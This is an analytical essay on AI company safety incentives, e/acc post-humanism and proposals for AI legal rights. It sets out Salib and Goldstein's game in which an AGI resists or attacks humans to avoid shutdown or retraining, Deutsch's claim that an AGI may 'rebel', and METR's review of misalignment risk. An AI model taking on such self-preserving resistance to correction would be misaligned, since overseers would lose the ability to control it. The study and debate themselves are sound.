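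The filing shows how much pressure Anthropic is under to sell. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, from November 2026, Fortune puts the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at about $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal roughly 13 years of sales. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand is low, and missing one payment could trigger defaults on other debts. A company in this position would find it very expensive to hold back a profitable model for a year. Anthropic isn't desperate, though. Mowshowitz also notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its sales were growing fast.

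Anthropic admitted in the filing that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than the safety measures meant to go with them. Lawyers write these risk disclosures to protect companies from lawsuits and include everything that might go wrong, so the admission is weak evidence of how likely this is. But other companies don't list the end of humanity as a risk, and Mills calls Anthropic the first in modern history to go to such extremes. Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and understating how much it would be willing to give up for safety, presumably to sound like a normal investment.

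Investors, however, will have little power to force Anthropic to go faster. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, published by Fortune in October 2026, reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they will keep this share even after doing so. Their control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

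This addresses one weakness that the OpenAI crisis exposed, because shareholders can't remove the founders for being careful, though they also can't remove them for being reckless. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he describes it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. The structure therefore depends heavily on the judgement of seven people, who are also racing against OpenAI and Google.

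Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. The dispute shows that an AI company will sometimes give up business for a principle. It also shows that a large customer may want fewer safeguards, which accelerationists overlook in their reply. Some ordinary investors might also value Anthropic's shares less because of its public-benefit duties, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

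METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

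Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily letting outsiders see confidential evidence and criticise its work in public. The finding is still worrying because limited capability is the protection that Anthropic and its rivals are working hardest to remove.

Several employees lost confidence in their companies that autumn. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports wrote that month.

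Two resignations from companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence of how the rest feel, and people who leave in protest are bound to be more critical than those who stay. Still, these two knew more than most outsiders, and Robinson's job was to tell the public how safe OpenAI's models were. Employees also have real power, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when staff threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. An employer would find it hard to ignore a few hundred researchers who made the same threat over safety, but each worried researcher who resigns alone makes such a joint threat less likely.

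### Unlikely to be safe, or less safe than it should be?

There is good evidence that AI companies will provide too little safety. They would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, insurers may be unable to cover the rest, and customers cannot judge rare risks. The companies do provide some safety by running tests, publishing some of the bad results and sometimes turning down business.

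Studying incentives can't by itself show that a safe outcome is unlikely, because whether AI companies' efforts are enough depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Even careless companies may manage it if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, while companies with excellent incentives could fail if it is very hard. METR's review suggests that present efforts are enough for present models, but this may change as models improve.

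The incentives can also change. In the race model, safety rises when teams trust one another more or merge, and it would also rise if a regulator penalized any team that cut corners. This helps explain why the heads of AI companies have called for slower development across the industry while declining to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing similarly, as saying that the company will let outside evaluators in on its own but wants the other measures to apply to everyone.

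Liability law could make developers pay for more of the risk they create, but courts usually award damages after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award them and no money to pay them. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts should make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. A company whose agent escaped its controls and did $1 million of damage might then owe far more than $1 million. This would give developers a reason to prevent even the first catastrophe, provided that smaller accidents of the same kind came before it. Developers could have less reason to prevent harm if lawmakers gave AI systems legal personhood and developers used it to shift liability to their own products.

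## 2022 to 2025: arguments that AI could succeed humans or hold rights

The best-known early texts of effective accelerationism, including Verdon and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) and Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, do not call for legal personhood or other legal rights for AI. On which minds matter in the long run, Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as nerve cells or computer chips. They added that post-humanists such as Jezos thought intelligence would have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars.

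Their reasons were partly practical, since most of the universe's free energy lies far outside the solar system. They also found it parochial to insist on the human form, and predicted that people would one day see that insistence as they now see the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They argued that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its own offshoots.

Even if that is true, it gives humans no reason to welcome an offshoot that replaces them. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. We are glad to be here, but a Neanderthal who understood what was happening would have had good reason to object.

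The founders sounded more conventional when they talked about the AI of their own day. In a March 2023 audio chat with the musician Grimes, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), Verdon said, "We want AIs that work for humans," and bayeslord wanted to use the models as predictable tools. Later, Verdon called e/acc "substrate agnostic" and hoped that consciousness would spread through the stars by every available path. The two views are compatible if AI systems are tools now and successors in the distant future, but he didn't explain who would decide when the tools should become successors. Grimes said that before she had children, she wouldn't have minded humanity dying out as long as consciousness continued. Now she wanted to "fight for humans", and she pointed out that most people hadn't consented to what AI developers were doing.

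Verdon came closer to demanding rights for AI when he asked Fridman about free speech. But an interview question falls short of a legal programme, and a rule against censoring AI systems could exist only to benefit their users.

A year later Verdon discussed a "Second Amendment for AI" with Reason. The Second Amendment to the US constitution protects people's right to keep and bear arms, and Verdon similarly wants people to be able to own and run powerful AI, so that no single company or government controls it. Such a right would belong to people rather than to AI systems, and it would conflict with AI rights, because if an AI system were a person, a right to own it would be a right to own a slave.

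### Four claims that critics merge

Many critics treat e/acc's post-humanism as indifference to human extinction. Business Insider claimed in a December 2023 headline, quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, that the movement "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI" as long as its members make money from it. Bloomberg journalist Ellen Huet found some of the movement's ideas deeply unsettling, especially Verdon's post-humanism and the idea that natural selection could make AI the dominant species. Verdon has said much that such critics can cite, but they tend to treat four claims that people can hold separately as a single position.

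| Claim | Who holds it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minds need not be biological | Verdon, Bostrom and most transhumanists | Whether any existing AI has a mind |
| AI may outlast humans | Verdon and Land expect it, and Bostrom warns of it | Whether that would be good |
| AI's replacement of humans would be acceptable | Land, and Verdon in some of his statements | Whether people would die violently or gradually choose to change |
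| AI systems should have legal rights now | Not a demand in e/acc's best-known early texts | Which rights, and for which systems |

None of these claims implies any of the others. Someone can believe that a computer could have a mind without expecting AI to outlast humans, or expect AI to outlast humans while doubting that it will feel anything. Calling the replacement acceptable also requires a value judgement, which doesn't follow from believing that AI minds are as good as human ones and will probably outlast them. Legal rights don't depend on having a mind, since companies hold them, and a person who believed that chatbots suffer could want to protect them while insisting that they never replace humans.

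Some accelerationists do accept that AI could replace humans. The 2023 essay in Palladium describes two groups among those its writer pressed about extinction. "Naive optimists" assumed that AI would be wonderful because technology always had been, while "honest extinctionists" expected machines to replace humanity and still wanted to speed this up. A critic who looked at surveys of people with "e/acc" in their profiles estimated that perhaps 15 per cent would accept extinction, so the view seems to be a minority one even among them.

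Verdon's own position is harder to classify. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises Silicon Valley's visions of the future, collected many of Verdon's statements in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Verdon wants to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", which need not mean human life, and he and a colleague called the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". By that standard, human extinction would be less bad if conscious machines survived. Many people would agree if an asteroid had killed everyone, since someone would be left to remember human culture, but they would feel differently if the machines had done the killing. Verdon doesn't say that machines may kill people, and he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero". His position is therefore less sinister than critics suggest,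 but it depends heavily on that forecast being right.

Torres mainly argues that supporters of e/acc and longtermism, the part of effective altruism concerned with the far future, want nearly the same future. Both groups hope for an enormous civilisation spread across galaxies, perhaps made up entirely of digital minds. Verdon and bayeslord contrasted e/acc with transhumanism, but Torres replies that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology either. Bostrom, for example, has written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres calls the quarrel a family dispute and considers the two sides "equally dangerous".

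The likeness holds for distant goals, but Torres understates the disagreement about the present. Someone who wants strict controls on AI because it might kill everyone this century could imagine the same future in space as someone who wants no controls. People alive today would still have good reason to care which policy was adopted.

Verdon has several replies to the charge that he would sacrifice humanity. He told an interviewer that his movement and effective altruism "both care about civilization and the benefit of all", and he is enthusiastic about joining human minds to machines. If people gradually became the successors themselves, nobody would have to lose out. But AI companies are mostly building systems separate from human minds, so his hope for a merger doesn't address the worry about what they are building.

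Verdon had to defend his values in February 2024, in a three-hour debate with Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, on MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Leahy asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum, a hypothetical event in which space would fall into a lower energy state and destroy everything in it. A viewer's post, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, called the question bad faith. It would be a reasonable question for someone who valued only the production of entropy, as a literal reading of the 2022 notes suggests, but Verdon doesn't hold that view. According to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, he briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values.

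This concession is important because, if other things matter too, a smaller civilisation that still includes humans could be better than a larger one that doesn't. But in his July 2026 interview with Hsu, Verdon again gave captured energy as the measure of what is good.

Verdon and bayeslord also addressed the worry that machine successors might feel nothing. They wrote that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, so conscious ones would win. Consciousness may well have helped animals to survive, but machines might succeed without it, just as aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. If Verdon is wrong about zombies, replacing humans with AI would bring about the outcome he calls the worst, so he has more reason than most people to settle the question beforehand.

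### Deutsch's argument that a general intelligence would be a person

Some years before e/acc existed, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued that controlling a true AGI would be slavery. Amjad Masad, who founded the programming company Replit, raised the argument in the 2023 chat with Andreessen that diyhpl.us transcribed. Masad said people had made fun of Deutsch for calling AGIs moral entities, but that humans are the only general intelligences we know of, and we think of humans as moral entities. He concluded that building an AGI and keeping it prisoner might be "fundamentally immoral". The speakers moved on without proposing rights for AI.

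In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that a computer that creates new explanations the way humans do would be a person. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that all new explanations come from creative guessing and criticism, whether in a brain or in a computer. A child who watches an adult light a fire, for example, has to guess what each action is for and then correct the wrong guesses. A mind that works this way must be able to question anything, including its own goals, so Deutsch concludes that ideas such as culture, disobedience and morality apply to it as they do to humans.

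He contrasts this with chess programs, which engineers improved by confining them ever more tightly to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it might prefer an interesting position to a winning one, invent a different game or refuse to play. Deutsch thinks that building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child who couldn't choose a path in life. He says such a being would be "morally entitled to rebel". In a passage in Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he says that treating an AGI like any other program would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny".

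Deutsch does not apply this to the AI of 2019. Giving Siri humiliating tasks might be weird, he wrote, but it doesn't harm Siri. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI at all. Anyone who cites him in support of rights for a chatbot therefore has to show that the chatbot meets his standard. Doing difficult work isn't enough, because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing one's own motivations (reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

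One difficulty with Deutsch's argument is that it rests on creativity and leaves out feeling. Slavery is terrible largely because it makes people suffer and keeps them from living the lives they could have had. If a machine could invent scientific theories but felt nothing, it isn't obvious that making it obey would wrong it. Nobody has shown that creativity always comes with an inner life, though Deutsch may believe it does.

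Another difficulty is that developers might build AI systems that want to serve. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales calls an AI's servitude willing if the AI desires it and has no conflicting desires. Slave owners forced people to give up their families and plans, whereas serving would not thwart a willing servant's plans. Breeders have given border collies a strong urge to herd sheep, and few people think this wrongs the dogs.

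Deutsch could say that a system with fixed desires isn't an AGI, and that a real AGI might stop wanting to serve. But humans are people even though they don't choose to feel hunger or to love their children. Bales, who assumes for the sake of argument that some future AI systems will have moral status, opposes making them willing servants. Most people would similarly be appalled if parents engineered a daughter to want nothing except to clean their house, even though she would be perfectly content.

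The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that courts couldn't punish an AGI, because it could always restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy, and a court could take those possessions away. He compares an AGI that sends a copy to commit crimes to a gangster who sends his men, a situation the law already covers.

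This is a good answer about punishment, but Deutsch wants AGIs to have full human rights, which would include the vote. In a town with 10,000 voters, an AGI that could afford 10,001 copies would win every election. Lawmakers could give all the copies one vote between them, but the copies' experiences would diverge as soon as they started running, and after a few years they might be as distinct as siblings.

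Deutsch also expects rights to make AGIs safe, because people who belong to an open society have no inherent tendency to violence. Humans, however, are born with a capacity for affection and guilt that upbringing can shape. An AGI might lack this capacity, and nobody knows how belonging to a decent society would affect it then.

### Discrimination by substrate

A writer in the effective altruism movement has argued for AI freedom, saying it is wrong to discriminate between minds based on what they are made of. We let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and use them to become powerful. The writer sees no good reason to deny an AI those freedoms if it had the kind of mind that entitles a human to them.

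To support this, he imagines that scientists could genetically engineer people and that someone proposed to "align" them with their parents. These people would exist only to serve their parents, and any who developed other wishes would have them forcibly rewritten. Most people would be horrified, he argues, yet AI researchers discuss doing much the same to AI systems. If both kinds of being had equally rich minds, they would differ only in what they were made of.

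The writer shares Verdon and bayeslord's premise that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, but uses it to defend a peaceful decline in humanity's share of power, in which people keep their rights and get richer. He rejects any violent replacement. His model is the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution, although many of its members did well by investing in railways and factories.

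The example of the aristocrats is encouraging only in some countries. English landowners mostly kept their estates, but Russian landowners lost theirs in 1917, and many lost their lives. English landowners also shared a country with the people who overtook them, ate the same food and often married their children, none of which would be true of humans and AI.

The comparison with engineered humans works better, but it assumes that the AI has a rich inner life. The writer gives reasons to expect this, such as how widespread consciousness seems to be among animals. He also leans towards the view that preferences are enough for moral worth, even without pleasure or pain, a standard an AI could meet fairly easily. Someone who thinks moral worth requires feeling would want evidence that the AI feels anything, and scientists still disagree about what consciousness depends on, even in humans.

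AI systems also differ from children in ways other than substrate. A company chooses much of what its AI will want and can quickly make a million more of them. Parents have some influence over their children's politics, but they can't produce a million voters to support their own interests. A lawmaker could refuse AI systems the vote for this reason, regardless of their substrate. The writer accepts practical reasons for caution and wants to extend freedoms gradually, because we know far less about how AI systems will behave than about how children will.

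### Rights as a way to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), which circulated as a draft from 2024, argues that humans should protect themselves by giving AGIs some rights. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. In its example, a company has an AGI whose goals match the company's by 40 per cent, and could replace it with one whose goals match by 80 per cent. The company will want to switch the first AGI off or retrain it. The AGI couldn't pursue its goals after that, so it has a reason to resist. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but a fight would endanger everyone.

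Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack by humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it, and an attack by the AI is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
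| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could each have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

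The obvious remedy is to protect the AI from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding companies to delete it, while still letting them make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a transfer from humans to an AI that obeys. Call the transfer t. When humans exploit an obedient AI, the AI now gets t instead of nothing, and humans get 5,000 − t. The AI will obey only if t is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone only if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000. So the arrangement works if

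1,000 < t < 2,000

Salib and Goldstein choose 1,500. The result is peaceful but odd, because it is safe only while humans keep exploiting the AI. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, its best option would be to attack them, for a payoff of 5,000.

It is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be both more than 1,000 and less than 999. The AI might not believe the promise, since humans give something up whenever they treat it better, and they could change the law later. Humans who expected AI to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack while they could still win.

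Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AGI might trade humans a cancer treatment for computing time to use for its own goals. Both sides gain from such a trade, whereas protection from deletion requires a sacrifice from one of them. Salib and Goldstein expect peace to come from billions of small bargains that are together worth more than either side could gain from war. They don't rely on a treaty in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it.

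Their numbers show how much trade this would take. Suppose that peace brings each side its 3,000 plus future trade worth V. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, so peace is the better choice when

3,000 + V > 5,000

which means that V must be more than 2,000. If trade is worth 3,000, peace brings 6,000 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Both peace and war are now stable, and which of them happens depends on trust. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Peace can last there only if the AGI would gain less by fighting a trusting human than by cooperating.

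How much trust peace needs also depends on V. If p is the probability that the other side will attack, keeping the peace pays when

(1 − p)(3,000 + V) > (1 − p) × 5,000 + p × 1,000

If trade is worth 3,000, peace is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, peace is the better choice unless the chance of an attack is above about 89 per cent. This supports Salib and Goldstein's idea, provided that trade is worth that much to both sides.

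Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of roughly human ability, give or take a wide margin, and that condition may not last. Humans can simply control weaker systems, and much stronger ones might need nothing from humans and have little to fear from them. They think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time, but perhaps not valuable enough to live on, as happened with working horses. In that case, AI rights would help during a transition but fail when humans most needed protection.

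*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation, but adds that the conditions for it don't exist yet. Even developers can't read an AI's goals reliably, the AI has no reason to believe that humans care about its welfare, and it has no way to respond when humans break their word. Contract rights would help with broken promises, since an AI could sue, but humans would still find it hard to trust a trading partner whose goals they can't check.

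A critic of AI rights compared the proposal to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will make more of them if it can own property, but it might make more still if it also secretly started a pandemic, since AI systems don't fall ill. On this view, some AI will gain by breaking the law wherever the law draws the line. Supporters reply that an AI of human ability would risk losing everything it owned, and could get its paperclips more safely by buying them. Property does give an AI more to lose than if it expected deletion whatever it did, but the fear of losing that property deters only an AI that expects to be caught.

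### Off-switches, copies and owners

If an AI has rights, humans may no longer be free to switch it off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that rights often limit one another, as when laws against hate speech restrict free speech, and that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes combining rights with an off-switch by balancing rights in this way and by requiring due process. Just as police can arrest a suspect before a trial, operators could pause a dangerous system immediately but delete it only after a hearing.

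Pausing an AI is a sensible compromise between AI rights and human safety, and it harms the AI much less than prison harms a human. It is less effective at removing the AI's reason to resist, because a system that isn't sure anyone will turn it back on has nearly as much reason to avoid a pause as to avoid deletion.

Private-law rights avoid part of the problem with copies. A company that splits into ten subsidiaries gets ten bank accounts but no votes, and copies of an AI could be treated the same way. Someone would still have to decide whether one copy must honour a contract that another signed. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. They treat all of them as one player because they think copies with identical goals would probably act together. If the copies' goals diverged, a bargain with one would not bind the rest.

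*Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI, also leaves the question of how to count copies of an AI for later discussion. It goes further on property and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behavior) and of the computing power it needs to exist. A company would then have little reason to spend billions of dollars training a system that could leave on its first day. Lawmakers could let the developer take a share of the system's earnings until the developer had recovered its costs. Colonial employers used indentured servitude in a similar way to recover the price of a migrant's passage, and many found ways to prolong the debt.

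## The objection that machines could get rights before people do, from 2017 onward

Critics of AI rights object that machines could get rights before people do. An AI that could own property, sue and keep the computing power it runs on would have things that many people still lack. The United Nations refugee agency knows of about 4.4 million stateless people, many of whom can't get a passport, open a bank account or work legally.

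"Before" can mean earlier in time, as when a robot gets a passport while a stateless woman is still waiting for one. It can also mean higher in priority, as when a robot and a wheelchair user meet at a kerb and the law lets the robot go first. Getting a right earlier doesn't imply having priority. English companies could own property long before the law let married women do so in 1882, but they didn't automatically win disputes with married women.

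When Saudi Arabia gave a robot citizenship in 2017, Saudis complained that it was getting rights before people did. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk have argued that people should take priority over robots. These objections were aimed at the Saudi government, technology companies and academics who write about robot rights, not at effective accelerationism. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) comes closer to addressing the movement, because it accuses "tech bros and venture capitalists" of wanting to extend personhood to robots. But e/acc's best-known early texts contain no demand for AI rights, so the objection applies to the movement only where its followers want something similar, as Verdon did when he asked why free speech should belong only to biological minds.

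### Sophia's citizenship

On 25 October 2017, at an investment summit in Riyadh, the Saudi government announced that it was granting citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The company's founder said the news surprised him. WGBH (2017) reported that the summit was meant to attract foreign investors, whom the crown prince needed for projects such as Neom, a planned $500 billion city with more robots than people.

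Saudi women at the time needed a male guardian's permission to marry, get a passport or travel abroad, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Saudi Arabia Giving a Robot Citizenship Is Firing People Up*. Sophia had appeared on stage without the headscarf and long cloak that the law required Saudi women to wear. Within a day, Saudis and others had used the hashtag "Robot with Saudi nationality" nearly 30,000 times, and the hashtag "Sophia calls for dropping guardianship" soon followed. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman whose four-year-old had a Lebanese father, told Reuters that it "hit a sore spot that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't". Unlike Saudi fathers, Saudi mothers with foreign husbands did not automatically pass on their nationality.

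Migrant workers had a similar grievance. Under the kafala sponsorship system, their right to stay in the country depends on an employer. Makery's *The first robot citizen is a citizen of… Saudi Arabia* (2017) pointed out that millions of these workers had spent most of their lives in the kingdom without becoming citizens.

Sophia probably got no rights when Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship, although the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to Hong Kong robot Sophia* credited the robot with rights "ahead of real women and foreign workers". The British Council asked whether the robot could marry, vote or commit a crime, and nobody seems to have answered. A contributor to Cato Unbound thought the citizenship could mean anything from full equality with humans to a gesture with no legal force. No publicly known decree or court ruling gave the announcement any effect,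 and Hanson Robotics went on treating Sophia as its property. The Saudi dress code didn't apply to Sophia because the robot is a machine.

The case is therefore weak evidence that machines will get legal rights before people do. But Shaikh's complaint doesn't depend on the legal details, because her government had publicly offered a machine, as advertising, the status it withheld from her child.

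### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

Eight months earlier, the European Parliament had made a more serious proposal, out of concern about accidents rather than a wish to honour anyone. If a robot learns from experience and then injures someone, the victim may be unable to show that its maker or owner did anything wrong. Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider six possible remedies, starting with compulsory insurance like that for cars. The last was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

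The proposal would mainly have given robots a duty, and someone else would have had to supply the money. Parliament suggested it only for "the long run", and said in the same resolution that for now responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The idea of electronic persons still alarmed many people who worked on robots. In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create them, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts backed the letter, which called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The number had risen to 220 by the time UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* covered the letter.

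The signatories argued that no existing kind of legal status would suit a robot. If it had the status of a human being, it would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, which could conflict with people's own. If it had the status of a company, it would need people to represent and direct it. The first argument is about whose rights take priority, but Parliament hadn't proposed giving robots human status. The argument about companies is better, because a court could make the people behind the robot pay, so the robot wouldn't need to be an electronic person.

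The European Parliament came to share this view. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) said that harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It concluded that legal personality for AI was unnecessary, and that the law should instead hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. According to Lisa Siraganian's *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), later EU proposals dropped the idea of electronic persons altogether.

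### Bryson on who would avoid paying

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, disliked Sophia's citizenship because a citizen is supposed to be an equal, and nobody can buy an equal or switch one off. But she thought people should worry about companies rather than humanoid robots. She told The Verge (2017) that a company could use AI personhood to pass its legal and tax liabilities to artificial entities, at which point "the entire legal notion of personhood breaks down".

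Suppose a company owns 1,000 delivery robots, and each robot is a legal person with $50,000 in its own fund. One of them knocks down a pedestrian, whose injuries cost $2 million. If the pedestrian can sue only the robot, he gets $50,000 and has to cover the other $1.95 million himself. If he can sue the company, he can claim against everything it owns, including the other 999 robots. The company would also have less reason to make its robots safe if each accident could cost it no more than $50,000.

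The European resolution of 2017 partly guarded against this. Except in cases of property damage, victims were not to receive less compensation merely because a machine had caused the harm. But one of its six options would have limited the liability of makers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. A fund big enough to meet every claim would protect victims well, but compulsory insurance would protect them equally well without making the robot a person.

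*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) agrees with Bryson that a liability shield for AI would make an existing problem worse. Companies already use limited liability to avoid responsibility, though courts sometimes set it aside when owners have used it for fraud. But owners of AI may not need a new shield. *On Robot & AI Personhood* (2022) points out that a firm can own a robot and make contracts for it, so ordinary company law already meets most commercial needs. The delivery company could put each robot into its own small subsidiary today. Bryson is right about what owners would do with AI personhood, but it might give them only a modest advantage over what they can already do.

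### Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale's case against robot rights

Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale made the fullest case against rights for machines in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). The paper grew out of an earlier one by Birhane and van Dijk.

Birhane and van Dijk's metaphysical argument in *Robot Rights?* (2020) is that machines aren't the kind of thing that could have rights or be denied them. They base this on a theory of what people are. On that theory, a mind is the activity of a living body that has to keep itself alive and that learns what things mean by using them among other people, rather than a program that happens to run on a brain. Tools become part of this activity. A blind man feels the pavement at the tip of his cane, but no one concludes that the cane has feelings. Birhane and van Dijk think AI systems are tools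 in this sense, however much they sound like people.

Birhane and van Dijk illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man in another room. The man was an actor and felt nothing, but some of the volunteers were badly shaken. Birhane and van Dijk compare a lifelike robot to the actor, arguing that someone who torments it may become crueller but has done the robot no injustice. For the same reason, they reject Bryson's earlier suggestion that people should think of robots as slaves, since calling something a slave implies that it could have been free.

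This theory of mind has serious defenders, but so does the opposing view that the right kind of computation would be enough to produce a mind. The comparison with a cane has also become less convincing since 2020, because AI agents now make plans and carry them out over many hours. Planning doesn't show that an AI feels anything, but it gives researchers behaviour to study, which a cane does not. Even if the theory is right, it shows only that machines lack moral status. They could still be given legal rights, as companies have been for centuries without having living bodies.

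Birhane and van Dijk also object to a comparison that supporters of robot rights often make. The philosopher David Gunkel has argued that people who refuse to consider rights for machines reason like those who once denied rights to women and slaves. Birhane and van Dijk reply that slavery was wrong because it treated people as machines, so comparing slaves to robots repeats the insult. Their reply is fair to the people being compared to robots, but it doesn't quite answer Gunkel's point that people have often been confident and wrong about who deserves rights.

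The ethical part of the objection is about the harm AI already does, mostly to people with little power. Birhane and colleagues want the debate to be about limits on machines. In their Noema essay *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, Birhane and van Dijk describe how Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, was crossing a road in October 2019 when a delivery robot blocked the ramp to the pavement and left her stuck in the traffic lane. They ask whose rights should come first, hers or those of a machine that a company uses to make money in a public space.

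Ackerman's case happened in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania's later law only partly supports the objection. In 2020 the state legalised delivery robots on pavements and classed them as pedestrians. But American laws of this kind usually require robots to give way to people, so the robots gained a legal status without gaining priority. They got this limited status because delivery companies wanted it.

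In the legal section of their paper, Birhane and colleagues argue that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights. American companies have used their constitutional rights to spend money on elections and to resist rules that protect workers and consumers. AI companies could do the same by programming their products to claim a right "to be left alone by the state". The introduction also draws a comparison with gun owners, who are often intensely attached to their weapons. Birhane and colleagues think the Supreme Court has stretched the Second Amendment to put gun owners' rights above public safety, and they fear that judges could protect harmful AI in the same way.

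Verdon's "Second Amendment for AI" would give rights to people, not machines, but it could block regulation much as Birhane and colleagues fear machine rights could. This suggests that the danger they describe comes from constitutional protection for a technology, whether the machine or its owner holds the right.

They also call robot rights a "smoke screen" that lets theorists fantasise about kind machines while real ones harm people. This is in tension with the legal objection, because if AI rights could free companies from regulation, people need to debate them, if only to defeat them.

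### Company welfare programmes and the people who label data

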